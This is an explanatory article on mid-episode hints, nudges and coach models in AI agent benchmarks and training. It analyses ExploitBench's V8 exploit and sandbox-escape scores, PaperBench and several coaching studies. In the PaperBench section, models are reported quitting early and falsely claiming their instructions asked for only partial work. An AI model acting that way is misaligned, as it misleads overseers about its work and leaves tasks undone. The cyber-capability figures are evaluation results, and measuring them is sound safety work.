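# Mid-Episode Hints in AI Agent Evaluations and Training

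## What is a mid-episode hint, and how does it differ from the rest of the test?

A mid-episode hint is a message that reaches an AI agent partway through a task and steers what it does next. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, browse the web or play a game over many steps. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success. In both settings, the surrounding software often adds messages during the task, such as a warning that the last ten commands changed nothing, a note that twenty turns remain, or an instruction to continue after the model has stopped. In a finished product, it doesn't matter where the help comes from, but in a test,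 the score depends on these messages as well as on the model. In training, a model that learns with these messages may do worse without them.

### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, opens an attempt with a prompt that describes the task and the tools. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command and returns its output, called the observation. The model then chooses its next action based on as much of the exchange as the harness keeps. Each pass through this loop is a turn. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, count a turn as one round of model thinking plus one tool call, and allow 300 turns for each attempt to exploit a known bug in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. They set the limit in turns because prices and response times vary between providers for reasons that have little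 to do with skill.

The attempt ends when the model submits its work, stops calling tools, or runs out of turns. A grader then checks the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide calls one complete attempt a trial. "Episode" is the reinforcement learning term for the same thing, and it suits both training and testing.

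Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, count prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers among the parts of a harness, and any of these can change a score while the model stays the same. For example, a stray comma in a tool call makes a model fail under a strict parser but not under a lenient one. Anthropic likewise holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

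In training, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action from the input text. A reward is a number that scores an episode or a single step, and the grader usually provides it. A training rollout is an episode run to get a reward, which the training algorithm then uses to make the actions in high-reward episodes more likely.

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal description of a text adventure. The game has a hidden state *s*, which includes details such as where the player is and what each drawer contains. Each action *a* changes the state, and the player receives only a text observation *o* and perhaps some reward *r*. The policy therefore acts on text alone, and a hint is more text in the same channel. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026),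 the agent receives a pair (*o*ₜ, *h*ₜ) at step *t*, where *h*ₜ is whatever the harness adds to the observation. When *h*ₜ consists of hints, a run with them is a hinted run, and a run with all of them left out is a bare run. The hint effect is the difference in outcome between the two, for the same model on the same tasks.

A hint is any message that the harness, a second model or a person adds during an episode to steer the agent. A nudge is a hint that a fixed rule triggers and that contains nothing specific to the solution. A coach is a second model or a person who reads the run so far and writes hints for the agent.

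Developers can easily include nudges in a test without noticing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes testing software called Inspect. Its manual shows a minimal agent loop and lists urging the model to keep going as something a developer might add. The ready-made agent described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* already includes this feature. Unless the developer changes the setting, the harness responds to any reply without a tool call by sending a default message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement".

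### What sets one hint apart from another

The simplest trigger for a hint is elapsed time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, has an option that sends the agent a short note on elapsed time at 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the run. Another option sends a note encouraging the agent to use its resources better whenever processor use falls below half, with a five-minute wait between notes.

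A stall is harder to detect, since someone has to decide what counts as no progress. Choi and colleagues call it a stall when the agent reaches no new state for *k* steps, with *k* at five in a household text game, four in a simulated web shop and eight in a science game. They chose the smallest *k* at which the warning fires on at most 5% of the steps in successful episodes of an untrained model, so that it seldom interrupts an agent that is doing well. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, uses a much longer threshold, giving the hint in one detective game after 100 steps without progress towards a milestone. Because the benchmark's designers chose the milestones, the agent can learn from the hint's arrival alone that it has not been making progress towards one, which it might not have worked out for itself.

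Two other triggers are simpler to implement. A message can be sent when the model tries to stop, as with Inspect's default message, or when an observer decides to send one. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* documents how a person can attach to a running episode and type a message. The agent receives it at the start of its next turn, and the log marks it as coming from an operator.

A hint's content matters more than its timing. "Please proceed" gives the agent almost no information, and a budget notice gives it a number. A record of the agent's own actions gives it more, though in principle the agent could rebuild that record from its transcript. The harness of Choi and colleagues lists the places visited and left to visit, and counts how often a command has failed in the same situation. They state that it contains no hints, meaning no subgoals or solution steps. Its lines still count as hints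 under the wider definition used here, and a few also include instructions. The budget warning includes an instruction to commit to finishing now, and the failure line includes one to choose a different action.

Some hints go further and advise the agent on strategy. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent whose harness appends a summary to every tool result. Some lines only give facts, such as the number of new documents. Others tell the agent what to do. If it has searched without sorting what it found, a line headed "action required" instructs it to sort those results before searching again. The paper acknowledges that these nudges come from the harness and are not part of the trained policy's own capability. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) isolates the effect of advice by comparing a plain reminder with one that also suggests a direction. Both use the same detectors for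 repetition and fixation, so any difference comes from the suggestion.

The most revealing hints contain part of the solution. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, reports one task on which an unaided agent earned a checkpoint score of 0.31. The agent scored 0.62 when it was given the correct population data, which it had failed to derive from images. It scored 0.85 when it was instead told to treat the task as a knapsack problem (choosing the best set of items under a limit). In that last run, it applied the right algorithm to its own incorrect data, and its final answer was wrong. This is only one task, but it shows that a hint can raise a score substantially without producing a correct result.

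A hint can contain only information that its source has. A rule that counts steps cannot leak an answer. A second model may know no more than the agent does, or it may have the reference solution in its prompt, and readers of the results need to know which. A hint that is triggered automatically can still reveal part of the solution. In FlashAdventure, a rule decides when hints appear, but their text comes from complete walkthroughs cut into pieces, so they are hints rather than nudges.

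Finally, a harness may advise the policy or block its actions. The policy can ignore advice but not a block, which changes what its actions do and so, strictly, changes the environment. The harness of Choi and colleagues only adds text. They also tried a variant that blocked the actions it rejected, and their trained agent solved fewer tasks with it. Inspect's human operator can do both, by sending the model a message, interrupting it, or canceling a running command.

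### The border with prompts, tools and ordinary feedback

The task prompt can steer an agent as strongly as any hint. Zhu and colleagues separate the part of the prompt that defines the task, such as a customer-service persona, from the procedural scaffold around it. They find that the scaffold is about 200 words long in one harness and about 2,000 in another. But the prompt is complete before the agent's first action, so it cannot be adjusted to how the run is going.

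An agent has to call a tool, whereas a hint arrives without the agent asking for it. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that uses a language server, a program that analyses code and flags errors, in both ways. The agent can use the server as a tool by asking it where a function is defined. After an edit, the harness also sends the agent error reports it didn't ask for, which are hints. A test that includes these hints can't measure whether the agent would have thought to check for errors itself.

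The same information can be given in the prompt or during the episode. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of text adventures, tells the agent in the prompt only that a help command exists. Other benchmarks include in the prompt the command templates that the help command would have returned. On games from the TextWorld framework, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18% with the minimal prompt and 32% with the templates supplied.

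Ordinary feedback is what the environment would still return without anything the harness adds, such as a failing test or a locked door. This rule is harder to apply in two cases.

Error reports from a language server are feedback if the score is meant to describe work on developers' machines, and an aid if it is meant to describe work in a bare container. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) points out that a developer's machine usually has a language server running, while a test container may not. With a language server, the agent corrects a type error within the turn, whereas without one the error remains until the build and takes extra turns to fix. An early correction can change the whole course of the run, though Microsoft gives no figure for the difference. The harness may also change the reports before the agent sees them. openJiuwen's, for example, ranks them,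 removes duplicates and caps their number. The reasonable course is to count the raw reports as feedback wherever the intended users would have them, and to attribute the selection and any added advice to the harness.

The other case is a list of the currently valid actions, which helps a lot in a text adventure. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. To find those, their software, Jericho, saves the game, tries a candidate command, checks whether the hidden state changed, then restores the save and tries the next. They call this a handicap, meaning an aid given to the player, and ask researchers to report its use.

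ALFWorld, a household text game, also supplies such a list. According to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the list contains exactly the actions whose preconditions are met, and any other action gets the reply "Nothing happens.", whatever went wrong. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) show that the list removes the need to read the scene descriptions. They wrote a script that visits cupboards and shelves in a fixed order based on where objects were in the training games. At each stop, it ignores the description and checks only whether the list includes taking the target. The script solved all 134 unseen games. When they added false "take" entries at every stop, it solved 18.7%, while a version that read the descriptions still solved all the games. The list does not reveal a bowl inside a closed cupboard, because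 "take bowl" appears only when the description also shows the bowl.

Researchers disagree about whether a list of valid actions counts as a hint. Cui and colleagues call the list privileged information, because the framework generates and verifies it and a player inside the game can't see it. Supplying it raised Qwen3-8B from 18% to 39% on the same TextWorld games. Choi and colleagues keep the list in every condition, including the one they label "without harness", because the environment displays it anyway. Their comparison is still valid, since something present in every condition can't explain the difference between them, but their runs without the harness include information that Cui and colleagues would call privileged. The test used for the language server helps here too. A web shop shows its buttons, so a list of clickable buttons is close to ordinary feedback, while a kitchen doesn't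 show which actions will work, so a list of them is closer to a hint.

### One coding episode, run twice

In an invented example, an agent must fix a small scheduling library that returns the wrong time for jobs on the day the clocks go forward. The agent has a shell, a file editor, a submit command and 40 turns. The grader has eight tests that the agent cannot see.

In the bare run, the agent spends five turns reading the bug report and reproducing the fault. At turn 6 it edits the function that converts time zones, but its own test still fails. By turn 12 it has tried six versions of that edit, and it keeps trying more, always with the same error. At turn 22 it writes a paragraph blaming the test machine's clock settings and calls no tool, which the harness treats as the end of the run. Six of the eight tests pass, so the run counts as a failure.

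With a stall warning, a budget notice and a request to continue switched on, the same run could go differently. Lee and Brumley exclude these kinds of nudge from ExploitBench's headline score, the single figure by which a benchmark ranks models. The first twelve turns are the same as before, but the harness then adds a line reporting that one test has failed six times with the same error. The agent moves on from the conversion function to the code that calls it, and finds at turn 15 that the scheduler saves the previous day's clock offset and reuses it. It fixes this and starts tidying nearby code, but stops at turn 30, when the harness sends a notice that ten turns remain. At turn 32 it writes a summary and calls no tool, so the harness asks it to continue, or to submit if it has finished. The agent runs the full test suite for the first time since the fix and discovers that jobs set for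 the skipped hour now crash. It fixes the crash and submits at turn 36 with all eight tests passing.

The runs diverge after turn 12 and can't be compared like for like beyond that point. The budget notice has no counterpart in the bare run, which had ended by turn 22. The request to continue could have been sent in the bare run, which also stopped early, but the agent there was still stuck on the wrong function and might have spent eighteen more turns repeating the same useless edit. Each nudge could also have done harm. A stall warning can make an agent abandon a correct approach one edit short of success, a budget notice can make it skip the final test run, and a request to continue can lead it to break finished work.

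Those twelve turns aren't guaranteed to be identical, either. Models sample their replies with some randomness, so two bare runs may already differ at turn 3, and Zhu and colleagues observe that small differences can lead to different tool calls and different runs. One pair of transcripts is therefore not enough to separate the effect of a hint from chance. Deleting the hints from the hinted transcript does not recover the bare run, because they have already shaped the replies and observations that remain. Choi and colleagues make this point about their own stripped histories.

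## How much do automatic nudges change an agent's score?

To separate the effect of a nudge from chance, evaluators need to run the same tasks many times with nudges on and off. Lee and Brumley did this for nine models on ExploitBench in May 2026. The effect depended heavily on the model. With nudges from the harness, one model reached the middle of the grading scale on nine more of the 41 bugs, another on eight fewer, and most hardly changed.

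### How ExploitBench keeps score

Each task starts from a real V8 bug that the engine's developers have already fixed. The agent receives the vulnerable code and the fix, and must write a script that exploits the bug. Many security benchmarks record only whether the script triggers the bug. ExploitBench has sixteen flags, grouped into five tiers from Tier 5, the easiest, to Tier 1, the hardest. A script earns Tier 5 by running the faulty code, and Tier 4 by triggering the bug, for instance by crashing the vulnerable version of V8 but not the fixed one. Tier 3 requires some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain this kind of attack. Tier 2 requires reaching memory outside the sandbox, and Tier 1 requires taking control of the program, up to running any code the attacker chooses.

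The agent can submit scripts any number of times by calling a tool named "grade". A fixed program, not a language model, tests each script and returns the flags it has earned. A flag stays earned for the rest of the run, even if later scripts fail. But an agent that builds something good and never submits it gets no credit, and most of the higher flags count only if the script calls the grader's own check for them. The score therefore depends partly on how readily the agent submits, and one of the nudges acts directly on that.

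Each model had three bare runs and three nudged runs on every bug, with up to 300 turns per run. One model also ran in its vendor's own tool, which brings the total to 2,337 runs. Lee and Brumley pool the flags from a model's three runs on each bug, then count the bugs with at least one flag from a given tier. This suits their question of how far a model can get at its best. But because one good run in three is enough, a count can rise while the typical run gets no better.

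### The three nudges

In early experiments, some models stopped before they had used up their turns or reached the top flag, so Lee and Brumley added three nudges.

- The stuck nudge fires after 50 turns in a row without a grading call. It asks the model to submit whatever script it has, so that partial progress earns credit.
- The wrap-up nudge fires once, at 75% of the budget, which is turn 225. It gives the number of turns left and asks the model to secure the highest flag still within reach instead of starting something new.
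- The voluntary nudge fires when the model stops calling tools with turns to spare, and asks it to continue.

Lee and Brumley call the runs with all three switched on "adaptive coaching", although fixed rules send all the messages.

In the bare runs, the model already gets most of what these messages contain. The opening instructions tell it that it must not give up, should keep trying for higher flags, and can't lose a flag it has earned. According to the benchmark's website, which Lee and Brumley also wrote, the first message also states the turn budget. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of the harness repeating an instruction at a well-chosen moment. The number of turns left is new information, but the model could have worked it out by counting its turns.

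### Results by model

The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag in the tier, first in bare runs and then in nudged runs. The last column is the average cost of a run.

| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 41 → 41 | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | $204 → $299 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 41 → 41 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | $30 → $46 |
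| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41 → 40 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 40 → 41 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 → 41 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | $51 → $67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 → 29 | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 38 → 41 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | $6.49 → $7.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 41 → 41 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | $5.41 → $7.23 |
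| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 40 → 40 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most. The bug-by-bug results on the website show that with nudges it kept all 13 of its Tier 3 bugs and added nine, which is unlikely to be luck. On five of those nine, its runs without nudges had got no further than Tier 5. It did slightly worse at higher tiers, dropping from two bugs to one at Tier 2 and failing to take control of the program on the one bug where a run without nudges had done so.

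Kimi K2.6's bug count rose from zero to three at Tier 3 and from 16 to 21 at Tier 4. Its average rose slightly, from 2.44 flags per run to 2.63 on the website's leaderboard.

With nudges, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, escaped the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran code of its own choosing on 16 instead of 18. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos ran such code on 21 different bugs across both kinds of run. These counts imply that it succeeded on 13 bugs both ways, on five only without nudges and on three only with them. A split of five to three could easily be chance. Results on single bugs also varied widely. Mythos averaged 12 flags without nudges and 8 with them on one bug, and 8 without and 12.7 with them on another.

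The figure of 21 also can't be compared with the count of 18, because it pools six runs per bug instead of three and combines runs with and without nudges. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which tested its own models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify.

With nudges, the total Tier 3 count across all nine models rose only slightly, from 89 to 94 out of a possible 369, but the order of the models changed. Among the eight publicly available models, Gemini 3.1 Pro led at Tier 3 in the bare runs but came fourth in the nudged runs, behind GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

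The paper's headline result comes from the bare runs, but the leaderboard ranks bare and nudged runs in one list and labels the nudged ones. In June 2026, Mythos ranked first with nudges, at 69% of all possible flags, and second without them, at 68%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its ExploitBench results from that leaderboard. A reader who copies the top row without its label would present a nudged score as an unaided one. The models tested date from early 2026 and have since been replaced by newer ones, for which these figures may not hold.

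### The same model in its vendor's tool

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool for coding agents, which has its own prompts and method of trimming long transcripts. They modified it to enforce the turn limit and allow only the benchmark's tools. The website also includes Codex with the nudges switched on, a combination that isn't in the paper. The table below counts bugs by the hardest tier reached, and each column also includes bugs that reached a higher tier.

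| GPT-5.5 in | Tier 3 or higher | Tier 2 or higher | Tier 1 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, bare | 13 | 2 | 1 | $51 |
| Standard harness, nudged | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex, bare | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Codex, nudged | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

Changing the harness raised GPT-5.5's score at Tier 3 almost as much as the nudges did, at a fifth of the cost. On one bug, the change also let the model reach the last flag, which meant running code of its choice. Its best run without nudges in the standard harness had missed that flag.

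The nudges raised the number of sandbox escapes from one bug to ten in Codex but left it about the same in the standard harness. This is probably because GPT-5.5 tends to end its runs early in Codex, which Lee and Brumley say saves time, so there are more early stops for the nudges to reverse. If so, the effect of a hint depends on both the model and the harness, and a figure measured in one harness is a poor guide to another.

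This result also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. Lee and Brumley write that coaching and transcript management don't appear to be a barrier to capability, but can cut the time and money a model needs to reach it. That is a fair summary for Codex alone, but nudges raised the cost per run for eight of the nine models. In Codex, they also came with nine more sandbox escapes, so they seem to have done more than save time and money.

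### Submission, persistence and budget

A nudged score can rise because the agent submits work it had already done, keeps working when it would otherwise have stopped, or spends its turns differently because it knows how few remain. The first is a gain in record-keeping, while the other two change the work itself. Lee and Brumley always ran the three nudges together, and neither the paper nor its appendices give the number of times each one fired. Their published results still allow some inferences.

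#### Submission

If an agent has a working Tier 3 script in its folder but quits without submitting it, a bare run counts as a failure. With the stuck nudge, the same work would count as a success. Several models submitted late. Among bare runs that earned a Tier 5 flag, GPT-5.5 got its first at turn 62 on average, while Gemini, GLM and Sonnet took until about turn 140. Tier 5 requires little more than reading the fix, so these three models had probably gone long stretches without a grading call, and the 50-turn rule would have fired in many of their runs.

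GLM's results are the clearest sign of this. One in five of its runs without nudges earned no flags. With nudges, it reached Tier 5 on all 41 bugs, up from 38, and Tier 4 on 16, up from 13, while its Tier 3 count stayed at three. This is roughly the pattern to expect if nudges helped GLM submit the same work better, though failed API calls can also leave a run with no flags.

Besides collecting finished work, the stuck nudge can change what the agent does next, because the agent learns from the grader's reply which flags it has earned. Even an exact count of how often the nudge fired therefore wouldn't show how much of a later gain came from work the agent had finished before the nudge.

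A direct check would grade the work in the agent's folder without telling the agent. A later re-implementation of Lee and Brumley's benchmark, published by Generality Labs, can do part of this. It has an option that, if the agent never called the grader, makes the harness find the candidate scripts in the agent's folder and grade them. Using this option on runs without nudges would show how much work had gone unsubmitted, but it would miss an agent that submitted one weak script early and built a better one afterwards.

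#### Persistence

The main sign that nudged agents worked for longer is that their runs cost more. GPT-5.5's nudged runs cost 30% more than its bare runs, and for the three larger Anthropic models the increase was about 50%. Both kinds of run had the same limit of 300 turns, so the extra cost could come only from agents using more turns or doing more in each one.

Extra work did little for the weakest models. Haiku's cost per run more than tripled, but its score rose by only one bug at Tier 4 and not at all at Tier 3. MiniMax's cost doubled, and its score fell by one bug at Tier 4. Lee and Brumley observe that failed bare runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, and infer that ability held the models back, not the turn limit. Those runs alone can't establish this, because a run that stops at turn 90 doesn't show what the model would have achieved by turn 250. The nudged runs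 help support the inference for Haiku and MiniMax, since more work made almost no difference to their scores, but it looks less secure for GPT-5.5.

The comparison may also be unfair because GPT-5.5's nudged runs cost about $1,900 more in total than its bare runs. That money would have paid for 37 more bare runs, nearly one for each bug, and a best-of-four score can only equal or exceed a best-of-three. Still, a fourth bare run probably would not have produced the same nine extra bugs. On the 13 bugs where GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 without nudges, it did so in 31 of 39 runs. A model that succeeds so consistently on the bugs where it succeeds at all will seldom succeed on a fourth attempt after three failures. The nudges therefore seem to have helped GPT-5.5 in a way that repeated attempts would not, whether by prompting it to submit or by keeping it working.

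#### Budget

The wrap-up nudge is an instruction to settle for what the agent can still reach, so it should help the middle tiers and might hurt the top one. Mythos's results fit this pattern, with six more bugs at Tier 2 and two fewer at the top, but the timing supports only the Tier 2 part of the explanation. Mythos's bare runs first reached Tier 2 at turn 206 on average, with a wide spread, so a message at turn 225 arrives when many runs are close to a Tier 2 flag or have just earned one. But when Mythos went on to run its own code, it usually did so between turns 110 and 200, before the wrap-up message would have appeared, so that nudge probably didn't cause most of the failures at the top. The stuck nudge could have distracted the agent earlier in the run, or the difference could be noise.

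Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for the eight public models, so much of this could be settled without new runs. Anyone could count how often each nudge fired, check what the agent did in the next few turns, and see whether the flags that followed came from scripts the agent had written before the nudge.

### Gemini's failed runs

Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 16 bugs to 8 looks like the strongest evidence that nudges can do harm, but its nudged runs also had about three times as many API failures, in which the connection to Google's service broke down and the run ended. Lee and Brumley cite the drop when they warn that developers can't swap models and leave the coaching unchanged.

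Gemini's losses start at the lowest tier, Tier 5, where its count fell from 40 bugs to 29. A message telling the model to submit doesn't remove its ability to read a fix, which it showed in bare runs. On the website, nudged Gemini has no flags on 11 bugs, meaning that all three runs on each bug earned nothing. Bare Gemini has only one such bug. Those 11 bugs could account for the net loss of eight bugs at Tier 3 if they were ones where bare Gemini had reached that tier. The drop in cost per run from $28 to $20 also suggests that many runs were cut short.

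The nudges may still have caused some of the failures, for example by keeping runs going until the transcript grew too long for the service to handle reliably. The paper doesn't explain why failures rose. The result reflects the combination of Gemini, its API and the nudges, so it is weak evidence of how well the model follows such messages.

By default, the Generality Labs re-implementation treats a failure at the provider's end as an error rather than a score of zero, which would have kept most of these blanks out of the comparison. But if long runs fail more often than short ones, excluding failures also excludes many of the runs in which the nudges could have made the most difference.

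### PaperBench's earlier comparison

An older OpenAI benchmark produced a similar spread between models. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch. A language model graded each attempt against a detailed list of requirements, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met. The basic agent, adapted from one in UK AISI's Inspect, worked until the model ended the run or 12 hours had passed.

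Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, saying that the work was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The models often justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction. Starace and colleagues then built a second version, the iterative agent, which prevented models from finishing early, and ran three models in it.

| Model | Basic agent | Iterative agent |
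|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change more than tripled o3-mini's score and nearly doubled o1's, while Claude's fell by about a quarter. Claude led o1 by eight points in one harness and trailed it by eight in the other.

The iterative agent's setup did more than prevent early stops. The agent had no tool for ending the task, which is a restriction rather than a hint. If a reply contained no tool call, the harness added a message, much like ExploitBench's voluntary nudge. The system prompt was also different, and at every turn the harness told the model to take only the next step towards reproducing the paper. That instruction changes how a model works even if it would not have stopped early.

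Claude's score probably fell because of these other changes. Claude seldom stopped early in the basic agent, so preventing early stops could help it only a little, while an instruction to take one small step at a time could still slow it down. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They expect that Claude might beat o1's 24.4% if the only change to the basic agent were to block early stopping, but they didn't run that version.

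The longer runs improved only o1's score for writing the right code, which rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its score for getting that code to run went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference within the margin of error, and its score for matching the papers' results stayed at zero.

o1 also made little use of the additional hours. Starace and colleagues saved its work at intervals on a few of the papers and found that the score levelled off after about the first hour. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised its overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Most of o1's gain from the iterative agent therefore came from not quitting almost immediately, or from the new prompts.

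## What happens when a second model coaches the agent during the task?

A coach model reads the agent's run so far, so it can respond to a particular mistake, while a fixed rule can only detect that something has gone wrong. The coach's advice can be more useful than a nudge, but also more disruptive. In controlled tests, one coach raised an agent's success rate by 18 percentage points, and another lowered an agent's rate by about 26. The result depends on how often the agent fails without help, how good the advice is, and how well the agent handles interruptions.

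### From reading the run to writing a hint

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, built a typical coach for coding agents. After every five or ten steps, the harness sends the coach a transcript of the run and the coach's own earlier hints. If the transcript is too long, the harness cuts the middle and keeps the most recent steps and the beginning, which contains the task. The coach checks for twelve kinds of error, gives evidence for any it finds, and judges whether the agent is on track. It then writes a sentence or two of advice on each error. It is instructed not to suggest specific code or commands. The harness adds the advice to the agent's context before the agent chooses its next action. After step 100 of 150, the harness also states how many steps remain and recommends submitting soon, so the coached runs also include a rule-based nudge.

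Other coaches work on different schedules. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach that Meta runs for its own developers. It works in parallel with the agent, so the agent never has to wait, but a hint may arrive after the agent has moved on. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a coach that checks every action before the harness executes it. HiSentinel can allow the action, block it and send a correction as a hint, or pause the run to ask a person for missing information.

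Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs that supports checking early. In half of those runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12. The first visible sign of failure came only around step 16, so a coach that waits for visible trouble would often be too late.

### Repairs, harms and chance

Coaching can turn a failure into a success or a success into a failure. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of tasks failed in bare runs that succeed in hinted runs. The harm rate, *d*, is the share of tasks solved in bare runs that fail in hinted runs. If the agent fails a share *p* of all tasks in bare runs, the hint effect is

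*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). Suppose a coach repairs 20% of failures and harms 10% of successes. An agent that fails half its tasks gains five points from this coach, while an agent that fails a tenth of them loses seven.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain why a model that predicts failure well may still be a bad coach. They trained a small model to predict from the run so far whether the agent would fail. It rated a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning that failure was likely. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

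On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, even the least harmful version of the coaching lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 at best matched its success rate without coaching, and Qwen3-8B lost at least two percentage points. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, the household text game, where Qwen3-8B solved 5.8% of the tasks without warnings and 8.6% with them.

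The warning did not say what was wrong, so it was closer to a nudge triggered by a failure predictor than to full coaching. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much interrupting an agent hurts its performance, which varied widely between agents given the same predictor. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have added only four to eight points.

They suggest measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on about 50 tasks before deploying a coach. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the tasks, and the interventions repaired 12% of the failures and harmed 56% of the successes. These rates give a break-even failure rate of 82% and a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. The gain on the full set of 202 tasks was smaller, at 2.8 points. A pilot of this size can't measure harm precisely when the agent usually fails, because one pass through 50 tasks at this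 failure rate yields only five or six successes.

Some of the errors that hints appear to fix or cause are due to chance. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions about images, each answered in a single reply rather than over an episode. Three models answered the same questions twice without hints. On the second attempt, they corrected 6–16% of their earlier errors and got 2–3% of their earlier correct answers wrong. With hints from a small trained model, they corrected 46–62% of their errors and got 3–6% of their correct answers wrong, so most of the corrections were due to the hints.

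Agent runs vary more by chance, so comparing one bare run with one hinted run tends to overstate both how often hints repair a run and how often they harm one, although chance doesn't bias the overall difference. Gandhi and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each coached run with the first few steps of the bare run, up to the coach's first hint.

### Controlled tests on coding tasks

Gandhi and colleagues tested their coaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edits fix the problem without breaking anything else. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the coach, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, and the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

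To reduce the cost, they trained much smaller models to imitate Opus's feedback, then trained one of them further to prefer correct and clear advice. These coaches raised six agents' scores by 5.6 to 16.0 points. Coaching also lowered the total cost for some agents because they finished in fewer steps.

The quality of the advice mattered more than the presence of a second model. With an untrained 4-billion-parameter coach, Qwen3-32B submitted its work within the limit in 90.0% of runs, up from 74.8%, but solved only 10.2% of the tasks, up from 8.8%. Even after imitation training, small coaches often gave vague advice. In a sample of 132 critiques, a model judge rated only 29% of the trained coach's advice as both correct and specific. Another 53% was broadly correct but left out too much, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The judge rated 67% of Opus's advice as both correct and specific.

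HiSentinel's training addresses a different problem, that of telling in advance whether an intervention will help. During training, a teacher model judges recorded runs with access to what happened after each action. The sentinel learns from those judgments but receives only the task, the run so far and the proposed action, as it would in use. GPT-5.5 produced the labels, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of its proposed interventions, mostly because the agent's mistake was minor or the agent was already fixing it.

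Zhao and colleagues ran the coding agent Qwen3-Coder on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with and without several coaches. The three coaches in the table all use the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The step-by-step coach is an untrained version that checks each action before it runs. SWE-PRM is an earlier method that gives feedback every five steps, guided by a list of common errors.

| Coach | Interventions | Judged helpful | Failures repaired (of 35) | Successes harmed (of 15) | Tasks solved (of 50) |
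|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Step-by-step | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| SWE-PRM | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 | 22 |

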